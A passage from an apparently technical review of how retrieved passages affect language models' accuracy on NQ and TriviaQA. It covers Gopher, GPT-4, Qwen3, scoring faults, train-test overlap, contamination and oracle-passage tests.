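As model size increases, the benefit shrinks on all three measures on TriviaQA, but only the ratio shrinks on NQ. A ratio falls whenever the closed-book score rises and the gain in points stays the same, so a falling ratio is weak evidence that larger models need passages less. *NanoKnow* (2026) concludes that small models benefit more, based on passages multiplying NQ accuracy by 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 for its models in order of increasing size. The ratios could fall this way even if every model gained the same number of points.

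*REPLUG* reports that its best version, which uses a retriever tuned to suit language models, improves Codex by 12.0% on NQ and 5.0% on TriviaQA. These are relative improvements, which can be mistaken for percentage points. The score rose from 40.6% to 45.5% on NQ, a gain of 4.9 points, and from 73.6% to 77.3% on TriviaQA, a gain of 3.7 points.

The share of errors removed also has a weakness, because passages can correct some answers and make others wrong. All three measures show only the net change.

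### Gopher with Google results

Lazaridou and colleagues searched the whole web instead of Wikipedia. They sent each NQ question to Google as written, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut them into paragraphs of six sentences. They ranked the paragraphs by how well their words matched the question and kept the best 50. At least one of the 50 contained the answer for 85.0% of the questions, about the same as for DPR with 50 passages, even though nobody had trained the search engine on NQ.

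Gopher received one paragraph at a time, after 15 worked examples that each had its own evidence paragraph. It produced four answers per paragraph, or 200 per question, and the researchers picked one. To keep the comparison fair, they also drew 200 closed-book answers per question and kept the one to which Gopher assigned the highest probability.

| Condition | Answers per question | How they chose the answer | NQ, exact match |
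|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 1 | – | 21.7 |
| Open-book | 1 | – | 23.1 |
| Closed-book | 200 | most probable | 25.8 |
| Open-book | 200 | most probable | 32.7 |
| Open-book | 200 | product of experts | 38.4 |

The last method, the product of experts, combines several probabilities, including how likely the answer is given the question and the paragraph, and how likely the question is given the paragraph and the proposed answer. A paragraph about the wrong prize might make a name look like a plausible answer, but it would not make the original question likely. The researchers computed the extra probabilities with a 7-billion-parameter model and fitted the weights for combining them on a tenth of the data.

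The last row is 16.7 points higher than the first, but only part of that gain comes from supplying passages. Drawing 200 answers and keeping the most probable adds 4.1 points without any passage. Supplying passages, with the same number of answers and the same selection rule, adds 6.9 points, and switching to a better rule adds the remaining 5.7. The better rule requires a paragraph, so it has no closed-book equivalent.

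This breakdown depends on whether passages or extra answers are added first. With a single answer, passages add only 1.4 points, and the extra answers then add 9.6. Extra answers help more in the open-book condition, presumably because they come from 50 different paragraphs, so one bad search result matters less. The closed-book answers all come from the same prompt, and Lazaridou and colleagues found almost no improvement from drawing more than about 50 of them.

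The single-answer scores probably understate Gopher's ability in both conditions, because the researchers sampled its words partly at random, which sometimes produces a bad choice. The closed-book score of 25.8% fits better with the 24.5% and 28.2% that Rae and colleagues obtained with 5 and 64 examples, so 6.9 points is a better estimate of the passages' contribution than 1.4.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried the method on smaller models from the same family. With only five paragraphs from Google, the 7-billion-parameter model beat closed-book Gopher on NQ, although Gopher is 40 times larger. The smaller model had scored just 16.5% closed-book in Rae and colleagues' test with 64 examples. In a second comparison, with all 50 paragraphs, even the model with about a billion parameters beat closed-book Gopher. Finding a name or a date in a paragraph evidently takes far fewer parameters than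 storing it. On yes-or-no questions that needed several reasoning steps, however, models below 7 billion parameters scored close to chance with or without passages.

Passages should matter most for facts that the model cannot have learned. Gopher's training text ended in November 2020, so Lazaridou and colleagues selected 80 questions about later facts from another dataset, SituatedQA. Passages raised the score on these questions from 15.8% to 22.4%, and on the full set from 26.3% to 28.1%. The larger gain on recent facts fits the expectation, but it amounts to only about five questions. Even with passages, Gopher scored well below its full-set score on recent facts, and Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that it sometimes gave an outdated answer when the paragraph contained a newer one.

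### Why GPT-4 lost accuracy on TriviaQA

Ren and colleagues compared BM25 with RocketQAv2, a dense retriever that they trained on each dataset's training questions. Because the retriever was trained on thousands of questions similar to the test questions, "zero-shot" describes only the language model in these tests.

| Model | NQ, closed-book | NQ, BM25 | NQ, dense | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, BM25 | TriviaQA, dense |
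|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 11.2 | 23.2 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| LLaMA2 | 16.6 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 58.6 |
| Davinci003 (GPT-3.5) | 27.2 | 27.8 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| ChatGPT | 33.4 | 28.4 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 75.8 | 66.2 | 69.0 |

With passages from the dense retriever, all five models improved on NQ. On TriviaQA, Mistral gained 21.2 points and LLaMA2 gained 9.8, but ChatGPT lost 2.8 and GPT-4 lost 6.8. BM25 gave worse results throughout. Its passages lowered the scores of all three OpenAI models on TriviaQA and did not help GPT-4 on NQ.

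Passages also made the models' scores much more alike. The gap between the best and worst TriviaQA scores is 39.6 points closed-book but 12.2 points with dense retrieval, and GPT-4 no longer comes first. On NQ the gap shrinks from 23.4 points to 10.2. Passages seem to move every model's score towards a level that depends mostly on the retriever, which raises the weaker models' scores and can lower those of the stronger ones.

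A little algebra shows how this could happen. Suppose a model follows the passages on a fraction *f* of the questions and otherwise answers as it would have done without them. Let *s* be the accuracy of the answers it takes from passages, and *m* the accuracy of its unaided answers to those same questions. Then

gain = *f* × (*s* − *m*)

The gain is negative whenever the passages are less reliable than the model's own memory. Mistral's memory is poor, so almost any decent passage helps it. GPT-4 answers three quarters of the TriviaQA questions correctly without passages, and ten passages that include plausible wrong answers can easily lower that score.

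The formula also shows why the gain is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its stored knowledge. GPT-4 would lose 6.8 points if it followed the passages on 85% of the questions and scored 8 points lower on those, or if it followed them on 40% and scored 17 points lower. A gain near zero could mean that the model ignored the passages, or that it followed them closely and they were about as reliable as its memory.

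Ren and colleagues manually examined questions that the OpenAI models had answered correctly without passages but incorrectly with them. In a large share of cases, the model had extracted the wrong content from a passage. They suspect that using several passages adds noise, which harms a model that already does well. The prompt allowed the models to fall back on their own knowledge, so the instructions did not force these errors.

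Ren and colleagues used samples of 500 questions, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. If passages changed whether the answer was marked correct on a quarter of the questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points in either direction. GPT-4's loss is larger than that, but ChatGPT's is not. ChatGPT's F1 score also falls only slightly, from 75.3 to 74.7. GPT-4's F1 score falls by 6.5 points, so its loss is unlikely to come only from how its answers were worded.

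Baselines also differ between studies. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) lists closed-book scores for GPT-4 of 40.3% on NQ and 84.8% on TriviaQA, which are 5.7 and 9.0 points above Ren and colleagues' figures. These differences are as large as many of the gains from retrieved passages. Subtracting the higher TriviaQA baseline from Ren and colleagues' open-book score would give a loss of 15.8 points instead of 6.8.

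### How much worked examples and passages overlap

Ram and colleagues found that retrieved passages raised NQ scores by 18 to 19 points in prompts without worked examples. Worked examples alone had raised Gopher's closed-book score by about as much, which raises the question of whether the two gains add up. Lin and colleagues tested this directly by prompting LLaMA 65B with passages, with worked examples, with both, and with neither.

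| | No passages | With passages | Gain from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, no examples | 5.2 | 28.8 | 23.6 |
| NQ, 5 examples | 31.6 | 42.3 | 10.7 |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 55.8 | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| TriviaQA, 5 examples | 71.8 | 74.9 | 3.1 |

The gains from examples and from passages overlap heavily. On NQ, examples alone add 26.4 points and passages alone add 23.6. If these gains added up, the model would reach 55.2% with both, but it reached 42.3%. On TriviaQA, the sum would be 88.6%, and the model reached 74.9%.

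The combined gain from examples and passages is bound to be smaller than the sum of their separate gains, because a question that both would correct counts only once. A fairer benchmark assumes that each corrects its share of the errors independently, which would give 48.6% on NQ and 82.5% on TriviaQA. The actual scores are 6 to 8 points lower.

The most likely reason is that both improve the format of the answer. Poor formatting probably held the NQ score down to 5.2%. The original LLaMA paper reported higher zero-shot scores, and Lin and colleagues think this is because it counted any reply containing the answer as correct, whereas they required an exact match.

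Lin and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. They instruction-tuned the same model, meaning they trained it further on tasks phrased as instructions. Without passages, its average score on six other knowledge tasks rose from 16.6 to 24.9 when the prompt had no examples, and stayed at 46.2 when it had five. The tuning seems to have taught the model mainly what the examples would have shown it.

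If passages help with format, even an irrelevant one might raise the score. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) tests this on all 11,313 questions of the open TriviaQA set, using xRAG-7B, a model that takes passages in compressed form. Its F1 score was 19.4 with no passage, 24.8 with a passage retrieved for a different question, and 29.9 with the passage retrieved for the question being asked. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on having the right passage. The paper warns against treating that half as an exact measure of causal effect, and a model built to receive compressed passages may behave oddly without one.

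Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is not universal. When they put ten random passages that lacked the answer into the NQ prompt, only Mistral's score rose, by 1.2 points, while ChatGPT's fell by 8.6. Their closed-book prompt already specified a short answer, so the models had less to learn about the answer format from random passages.

Gains measured with worked examples therefore better indicate how many facts the passages supply. With five examples, passages raise LLaMA 65B's score by 10.7 points on NQ and 3.1 on TriviaQA. With 16 examples, they raise Codex's score by 4.1 and 3.2 points. Both models then score 42–45% on NQ and 75–77% on TriviaQA, although Codex was 9 points ahead on NQ without passages. Ren and colleagues' results show the same convergence with different retrievers and text collections.

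The choice among good dense retrievers seems to matter less than the choice between dense retrieval and BM25. Lin and colleagues tested three dense retrievers with LLaMA 65B and five examples on development questions. Open-book scores ranged from 41.2% to 42.1% on NQ and from 73.0% to 74.1% on TriviaQA.

### Whether the gain has shrunk in newer models

Retrieved passages still help small models a lot. In *RAG-R1* (2025), they raised the baseline model's exact-match score from 13.2% to 32.8% on NQ and from 36.0% to 47.6% on TriviaQA. The NQ gain of 19.6 points is slightly larger than any that Ram and colleagues found in 2023.

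Dong and colleagues' results for Qwen3 look quite different. They used about 2,000 questions from each dataset, turned off the models' reasoning mode and limited answers to 24 tokens. With five Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-8B gained 8.6 points on NQ and 1.4 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B gained nothing on NQ and lost 6.6 points on TriviaQA, almost the same as GPT-4's loss in Ren and colleagues' test.

The near-zero gain for Qwen3-32B on NQ is misleading because the model did use the passages. They corrected 12.3% of all its answers and changed another 12.5% from right to wrong.

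Qwen3-32B did worse with fewer passages. With one Wikipedia passage instead of five, its score dropped by 11.2 points on TriviaQA and 5.8 on NQ. Ram and colleagues had found that one or two passages gave LLaMA most of its gain, but their models had less stored knowledge. Relying on a single passage is also risky if the search often fails, as it probably did here. Dong and colleagues' index held 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, about a sixth of the usual 21 million, so many answers may have been missing.

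In a second set of tests on the same questions, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B passages from small pools that came with each question and usually contained the answer. Five of these passages raised its score from 54.1% to 84.1% on TriviaQA and from 23.7% to 65.9% on NQ. The TriviaQA gain was 30.0 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same model in the first set of tests.

The losses of the larger Qwen3 model, Qwen3-32B, are, if anything, worse under F1, which is stricter than the containment rule. Its F1 score on TriviaQA fell from 58.9 without passages to 47.7 with them. The model gave longer answers when it had passages, and F1 penalizes extra words while the containment rule does not. Passages therefore do not always shorten a model's answers, and their effect on answer format can reduce a measured gain as well as inflate it.

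Model size matters less once passages are in the prompt. Without them, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-8B by 14.1 points on TriviaQA, but with five Wikipedia passages the lead falls to 6.1. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) reports open-book TriviaQA scores for seven sizes of an earlier family, Qwen2.5. With the paper's own method of choosing passages, accuracy rose from 55.8% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 72.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A model about ten times larger scored only 4.2 points higher.

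Better passages, or better-written ones, can raise accuracy further. In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite retrieved passages to address the question more directly. With the rewritten passages, the accuracy of a frozen Llama-3-8B model rose from 42.6% to 44.6% on NQ and from 67.6% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. The rewriting sometimes added claims that the original passages did not support, but most of the content stayed the same, so a passage's value depends partly on how easy it is to use. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) similarly reports, from a manual check of retrieved text, that retrieval helped on NQ mostly when it supplied one concrete detail, such as a year, a number or a name.

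The gain from supplied passages seems to depend more on how well the model answers without them than on its release year. Models with low closed-book scores gained 15 to 20 points on NQ in both 2023 and 2025. Models that answer at least two thirds of TriviaQA questions closed-book gained a few points at most, and lost several when retrieval was poor.

GPT-5.2, one of the strongest current models, scored 90.8% closed-book on TriviaQA in Ma and Hewitt's tests, which is higher than Qwen3-8B scored with passages that usually contained the answer. On that dataset, ordinary search results could probably hurt such a strong model more than they could help it. But the Qwen3 tests ran with reasoning off, and reasoning might help a model reject a bad passage as well as recall more by itself.

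Most questions in NQ and TriviaQA are about long-established facts, so these results don't mean that search has become less useful in general. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested recent models on claims about facts that change, such as a company's quarterly revenue or whether a person is still alive. Search raised accuracy by 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and by 42.1 points for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI.

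## How scoring and dataset faults change the measured gain

A scoring program that rejects right answers lowers a model's score, but its effect on the gain depends on which answers it rejects. Let *A* be the share of questions a model truly answers correctly with passages, and *B* the share without them. Let *r* and *s* be the shares of those right answers that the program rejects in each condition. If the program accepts no wrong answers, then

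measured gain = *A* × (1 − *r*) − *B* × (1 − *s*)

If the program rejects 30% of right answers in both conditions, the measured gain is 30% too small. If it rejects far more right answers in the closed-book condition than in the open-book one, it can show a gain even where the passages corrected nothing. The assumption that the program accepts no wrong answers is fairly safe for exact match. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a model grader compared 171,228 answers with their references and rejected none that matched exactly.

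### Right answers that exact match rejects

Kamalloo and Dziri estimated the rejected share by hand. They took 301 random questions from NQ-open and collected answers from 12 systems, which gave 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two annotators, who could use a search engine, judged each pair without knowing which system had produced the answer or whether it was a reference answer. A third annotator judged the 202 pairs on which they disagreed.

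The table shows six of the systems. The last column gives the share of annotator-accepted answers that exact match rejected.

| System | Passages | Exact match | Human grading | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | none | 12.6 | 71.4 | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | none | 33.9 | 75.8 | 55% |
| DPR | 50 | 45.9 | 58.8 | 22% |
| FiD | 100 | 47.8 | 64.8 | 26% |
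| FiD-KD | 100 | 50.8 | 73.1 | 31% |
| EMDR² | 50 | 53.2 | 73.1 | 27% |

Exact-match scoring marked as wrong 22–31% of the correct answers from the ten systems that used passages, and more than half of the correct answers from InstructGPT. The best open-book system led few-shot InstructGPT by 19.3 points under exact match but trailed it by 2.7 points under human grading.

Passages can raise exact-match scores without adding any knowledge. NQ's reference answers and most open-book passages both come from Wikipedia, so a passage can supply the reference answer's wording. For an NQ question about Beijing's former name, the only reference answer is "Peking". A model that answers "Jicheng", another correct former name, fails exact match. If it then copies "Peking" from a passage, its score rises, although both answers were right. DPR's reader, which can only copy words from a passage, had the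 smallest share of correct answers rejected.

Exact-match scoring could greatly distort the measured gain from passages. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly both with and without passages. If exact match rejects 55% of its correct answers without passages and 27% with them, the model scores 31.5% without passages and 51.1% with them, an apparent gain of 19.6 points.

Those rejection rates come from different models, so they probably overstate how much passages affect a single model. The open-book systems had also trained on NQ's questions and answers and learned what NQ answers usually look like. Kamalloo and Dziri's comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the passages.

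Exact match also rejected answers for reasons other than wording. Of the 493 answers that exact match rejected and the annotators accepted, 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference ("1960" instead of "July 4, 1960"). Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers accounted for 14%.

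The exact wording of an answer should matter more on NQ than on TriviaQA, because NQ accepts fewer variants. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 1.2 reference answers per question on NQ and 13.7 on TriviaQA. This difference may partly explain why passages usually add more points on NQ, but the counts do not measure how much it contributes.

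### One model under several scoring rules

Isolating the effect of scoring requires the same model to answer with and without passages, and two scoring rules to grade the same answers. *NanoKnow* reports such results for models with about 2 billion parameters on NQ questions, using supplied passages that contain the answer. It scores the answers by string matching (answer containment) and with a Qwen3-14B grader.

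| Model | Gain, string matching | Gain, model grader |
|---|---|---|
| karpathy d32 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Antigma d32 | 31.8 | 26.6 |
| renatocastro33 d34 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| victoremnm d34 | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| pankajmathur d34 | 24.0 | 25.1 |

The grader raised every closed-book score by about 3 points and changed open-book scores by between −2.4 and +4.3 points. Four of the five gains from supplied passages shrank, most of them only slightly. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, all five gains grew, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

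Strict exact match would probably distort the gain more, since it also rejects correct answers for being too long, as it did in Ma and Hewitt's closed-book test of GPT-OSS-20B. It lowers open-book scores too. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B model with retrieved passages averaged 32.6% over seven question sets when scored by exact match and 41.3% when graded by a model. Exact match had rejected "documentaries" because the reference answer was "documentary". The two tests used different models and questions, so combining their results would not give a reliable correction to the measured gain.

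Supplying passages can also cause exact match to understate the open-book gain. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* used questions about fictional facts, which no model could know from training. As the number of passages grew, the models wrote longer answers and their exact-match scores gradually fell. When the passages were varied, correctness as scored by a model grader rose.

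*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared five ways of scoring Falcon3-10B's answers: two measures of how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning, an estimate of how likely it is that the reference implies the answer (entailment), answer containment, and a GPT-4o grader. Across questions, the correlations between the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Containment and the GPT-4o grader agreed most closely with entailment.

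Dado and colleagues also report that the gains on individual questions are strongly correlated across metrics, so passages largely help with the same questions whichever metric is used. The average gain can still differ, because one metric can give consistently smaller gains than another even when the two are correlated. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, without passages and with five BM25 passages. The similarity score is the one from a model that reads the answer and the reference together.

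| Model and metric | NQ, closed → open | TriviaQA, closed → open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity | 0.306 → 0.345 | 0.566 → 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | 0.439 → 0.329 | 0.680 → 0.636 |
| Falcon3-10B, similarity | 0.221 → 0.284 | 0.474 → 0.591 |
| Falcon3-10B, entailment | 0.309 → 0.387 | 0.607 → 0.706 |
| Falcon3-10B, GPT-4o grader | 0.380 → 0.477 | 0.623 → 0.764 |

For Llama, whether passages help or hurt depends on the metric. One possible explanation is that the model added details from the passages that a short reference does not imply, which would lower the entailment score even if the answer was right. With a dense retriever, Llama's entailment score rose on both datasets, so the quality of the passages must matter as well.

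Falcon is an exception to the usual pattern, because it gained more on TriviaQA (14.1 points) than on NQ (9.7) when GPT-4o graded the answers. Scoring may explain some of this, but so may the retriever, since BM25 finds a passage containing the answer more often for TriviaQA questions.

### Mistakes by model graders

Model graders generally agree with people better than string matching does. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), the least reliable of three model graders had a correlation of 0.653 with human judgments, compared with 0.451 for counting an answer as right when its F1 score reached 0.3.

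Language-model graders have trouble with long answers. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT gave a confident, detailed answer about Jack Nicholson, who won a year later. Kamalloo and Dziri's annotators rejected 86 of InstructGPT's zero-shot answers, 47 of which contained unsupported claims. As a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, while GPT-4 accepted 9.

The InstructGPT grader scored closed-book, zero-shot InstructGPT 5.7 points higher than human graders did, and scored every open-book system 2.3 to 4.7 points lower than they did. A weak grader can therefore make the gain from supplied passages look too small when the closed-book answers are long and the open-book answers are short.

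Open-book answers are graded less reliably if they are longer than closed-book ones. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* used GPT-3.5 to grade NQ answers. GPT-3.5's grades agreed with human grades on 93.6% of the short answers from FiD, but on only 69.5% of those from Bing Chat, which searches the web and writes at length. Grades from simple string matching agreed with human grades on 82.3% of Bing Chat's answers.

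Human scores can be uncertain as well. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* reports two sets of them that disagree. On NQ, Bing Chat led GPT-4 by 3.6 points under string matching. One set of human scores cuts that lead to 1.1 points, and the other puts GPT-4 ahead. For ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, the two sets differ by 10 points on NQ. This discrepancy also makes the human-graded gap between NQ and TriviaQA uncertain.

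### Test questions that repeat training questions

Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 test questions each from NQ and TriviaQA and searched the same dataset's training set for questions that meant the same thing and had similar wording. They found at least one for 32.5% of the NQ questions and 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions. For example, NQ has a test question about who "plays" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* and a training question about who "does" his voice.

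They then split the test scores by type of overlap. The table gives NQ exact-match scores for two pairs of fine-tuned systems. The first pair is closed-book BART and RAG, a retrieval system that also uses BART. The second is a closed-book 11-billion-parameter T5 and FiD, which adds passages to a smaller T5.

| NQ questions | BART → RAG | Difference | T5 → FiD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.5 → 44.5 | 18.0 | 36.6 → 51.4 | 14.8 |
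| Question repeated from training | 67.6 → 70.7 | 3.1 | 77.2 → 71.3 | −5.9 |
| New question, answer seen in training | 10.2 → 34.9 | 24.7 | 22.2 → 48.3 | 26.1 |
| New question and new answer | 0.8 → 24.8 | 24.0 | 9.4 → 34.5 | 25.1 |

Test questions that repeat training questions greatly reduce the measured gain from passages, because a fine-tuned model can answer them from memory. On new NQ questions, passages add about 25 points. On TriviaQA, RAG beats closed-book BART by 15.4 points on repeated questions and by 28.4 on questions whose answers are not in the training set. Returning the answer to the most similar training question scores 26.7% on NQ, about the same as closed-book BART.

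Prompted models have much less opportunity to benefit from overlap between training and test questions. An NQ test question with a match in the training set has 2.8 matches on average. If a prompt contains 64 worked examples drawn at random from the 79,168 training questions, the chance that they include one of these matches is about 1 in 440. A prompted model can still benefit if its developers included the NQ training set in its training text.

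Overlap between training and test questions could also favour the open-book condition, because researchers often train dense retrievers on the same training questions. The retriever may then be tested on a query very similar to one it has already been trained to find a passage for. Lewis and colleagues' split does not separate this advantage from the benefit to the model that writes the answer.

### Test questions in a model's training text

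Contamination occurs when a model's training text contains the test questions, perhaps with their answers. It should reduce the gain, since a model that has memorised an answer needs a passage less.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training text of four LLaMA and three Pythia models for runs of at least eight tokens that also appeared in test questions. They then subtracted each model's score on the questions with little or no overlap from its score on the full set. On TriviaQA, this difference was positive and statistically significant for all seven models under two of the four search methods. On NQ, it was positive and significant for no more than two models under any method.

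This comparison does not prove that memorising the test caused the advantage, because questions whose wording appears in the training text may ask about better-known facts. Shared wording can also be harmless. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of NQ is contaminated and that this has "virtually no effect on the performance". NQ's questions are search queries, so many of their phrases probably occur in ordinary web text without the answer.

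Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for more direct evidence in four recent models. They let each model keep writing after it answered a question and checked whether it produced other test questions with their answers. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 80.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. On TriviaQA, no model reproduced more than 0.3% of the questions.

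The models' closed-book scores on TriviaQA ranged from 84.3% to 88.9%. Giving them no credit for the questions they reproduced lowered these scores by at most 0.3 points, so the word-for-word copies of the test that this method can detect explain very little of the scores. A model might still remember an answer without reciting the question. Qin and colleagues did not test NQ.

### Ambiguous, wrong and outdated reference answers

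Before grading, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* removed questions whose answers change over time and questions with clearly faulty reference answers. This cut NQ by 16%, from 3,610 questions to 3,020, but cut the TriviaQA sample by only 3%, from 2,000 to 1,938. These faults are therefore more likely to affect the gain on NQ.

Some of NQ's reference answers are wrong. The reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico today is "K'iche", but Kamalloo and Dziri give the correct answer as Mestizos. Other questions have more than one right answer. For example, the correct date for the next episode of *iZombie* could change each week.

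Ambiguous questions and annotator mistakes probably both favour the open-book condition. A retrieved Wikipedia passage may contain the annotator's interpretation of the question or the same mistake, and a model that copies it scores a point. But a search can also return a passage that supports another interpretation, and neither study measures which happens more often.

Outdated answers have a similar effect when the passages come from the annotators' period. One NQ question asks for the corporate tax rate in Great Britain. The main rate was 19% in 2018 and rose to 25% in April 2023. An annotator reading Wikipedia in 2018 would have marked 19%. A newer model that answers "25%" from memory is marked wrong, even though that is the current rate. If it receives a passage from the usual December 2018 snapshot and copies "19%", it is marked correct, so the measured gain rises even though the passage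 has replaced a current answer with an outdated one.

This problem should grow as models learn from newer text while the snapshot stays the same. Dado and colleagues still used the 2018 snapshot in 2026. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* removed 16% of NQ questions, which gives a rough upper limit on the effect of outdated answers. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the 16% includes questions with faulty references and questions whose answers have not yet changed.

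With live web search, outdated reference answers can lower the measured gain rather than raise it. Lazaridou and colleagues gave Gopher pages from Google, some of them possibly newer than both its training text and NQ's reference answers. An up-to-date page could then lead the model to a correct answer that fails exact match, while the older answer it learned in training would have passed. To measure the effect, researchers could give one model passages from an old and a new Wikipedia snapshot and grade the answers against both old and updated references.

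### The direction of each fault

A fault inflates the measured gain if it favours the open-book condition and shrinks it if it favours the closed-book condition. Directions marked "Argued, unmeasured" follow from how the tests work, but the studies discussed here did not measure them.

| Fault | Condition favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rejects right answers in different words | Usually open-book | Kamalloo and Dziri, across different models; four of five same-model NQ comparisons in *NanoKnow* |
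| Exact match penalises longer answers written with more passages | Closed-book | Falling exact match but steady or rising correctness in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* |
| Grader accepts long answers with false claims | The condition with longer answers | Zero-shot InstructGPT in Kamalloo and Dziri's test; effect on a same-model gain argued, unmeasured |
| Fine-tuned model has seen the test question in training | Closed-book | Lewis and colleagues |
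| Retriever has seen the test question in training | Open-book | Argued, unmeasured |
| Model's training text contains test questions | Closed-book | Higher TriviaQA scores in Singh and colleagues; at most 0.3 points from recited questions in Qin and colleagues; effect on the gain argued, unmeasured |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | Probably open-book | Argued, unmeasured |
| Answer has changed, passages from 2018 | Open-book | Argued, unmeasured |
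| Answer has changed, passages from the current web | Closed-book, if the model's memory is older | Argued, unmeasured |

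## Passages known to contain the answer

Oracle passages, which are known to contain the answer, help to show whether a model failed because the search missed the answer or because the model misread the passages. Any errors that remain with oracle passages must come from reading, scoring or the dataset. The difference between the oracle score and an ordinary open-book score shows how much the score could rise with better search.

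### Gopher with the right paragraph

Lazaridou and colleagues ran this test on Gopher alongside their Google experiments. For the oracle condition, they replaced the Google paragraphs with the evidence passage that NQ provides for each question. They sampled 200 answers per question in every condition below.

| Condition | How they chose the answer | NQ, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | most probable | 25.8 |
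| Google paragraphs | most probable | 32.7 |
| Google paragraphs | product of experts | 38.4 |
| Oracle passage | most probable | 61.7 |

The oracle passage raised the score by 35.9 points, and the best Google set-up raised it by 12.6, or 35% as much. This comparison slightly favors the search, because the Google set-up used the product of experts and the oracle condition did not. With the same rule in both conditions, the Google paragraphs raised the score by only 6.9 points, or 19% of the oracle passage's gain.

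Failed searches explain only part of the shortfall. At least one of the 50 paragraphs contained the answer for 85.0% of the questions, so missing answers could lower accuracy by at most 15 points. The loss would be about 9 points if Gopher, given paragraphs containing the answers, could have answered the remaining questions as accurately as the others. That leaves roughly 14 points lost on questions where the answer's words were somewhere in the paragraphs. On NQ, 89.4% of Gopher's answers appeared in the paragraph supplied in the prompt. A paragraph about the wrong person therefore tended to produce a wrong name, and the selection rule had to pick the right answer from among many wrong ones.

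Gopher's true oracle accuracy could exceed the 61.7% that Lazaridou and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Exact match rejected 22–31% of the correct answers from the open-book systems that Kamalloo and Dziri graded by hand. If it rejected the same share of Gopher's, the true oracle accuracy would be between 79% and 89%. The prompt also affected scores, which fell on every dataset when the question came before the evidence instead of after it. Lazaridou and colleagues expected better-chosen worked examples to raise scores. A better selection rule might also have helped, as it did with the Google paragraphs.

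### What the oracle passage adds for other models

Liu and colleagues gave several models NQ's long answer, the paragraph that annotators had marked for each question. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the answer, so their results are not comparable with Gopher's exact-match scores. The last column gives the share of closed-book errors removed.

| Model | Closed-book | Oracle | Gain | Errors removed |
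|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 50.4 | 74% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 48.4 | 74% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 27.8 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 32.2 | 73% |

For three of the four models, the oracle passage removed almost exactly the same share of errors, although the gains ranged from 32 to 50 points. Those three seem to use the passage about equally well, and their gains differ mainly because they made different numbers of errors without it. The exception, Claude-1.3, had the second-best closed-book score and the worst oracle score, so a model that answers more questions without a passage does not necessarily make better use of one.

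*ListQA* found the same with newer models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory, but above both once the prompt included the source page. The strongest models now make few reading errors on short documents. In *CORTEX* (2026), whose questions link facts from two documents, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% closed-book and 96.1% with both documents.

### Adding distractors and moving the answer

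When a real search finds the useful passage, it returns other passages with it. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues mixed the oracle passage with distractors, which are passages that a dense retriever ranked highly for the question but that contained none of the reference answers. They varied the position of the oracle passage, and the table gives accuracy at the best and worst positions tested.

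| Model | Closed-book | Oracle alone | 10 documents, best / worst | 20 documents, best / worst | 30 documents, best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | 56.0 | 88.6 | 76.9 / 61.0 | 75.7 / 54.1 | 73.4 / 50.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 72.1 / 58.5 | 68.6 / 52.5 | 66.9 / 51.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 62.9 / 58.3 | 60.1 / 55.9 | 59.9 / 54.8 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 60.2 / 56.2 | 56.3 / 51.8 | 54.1 / 49.0 |

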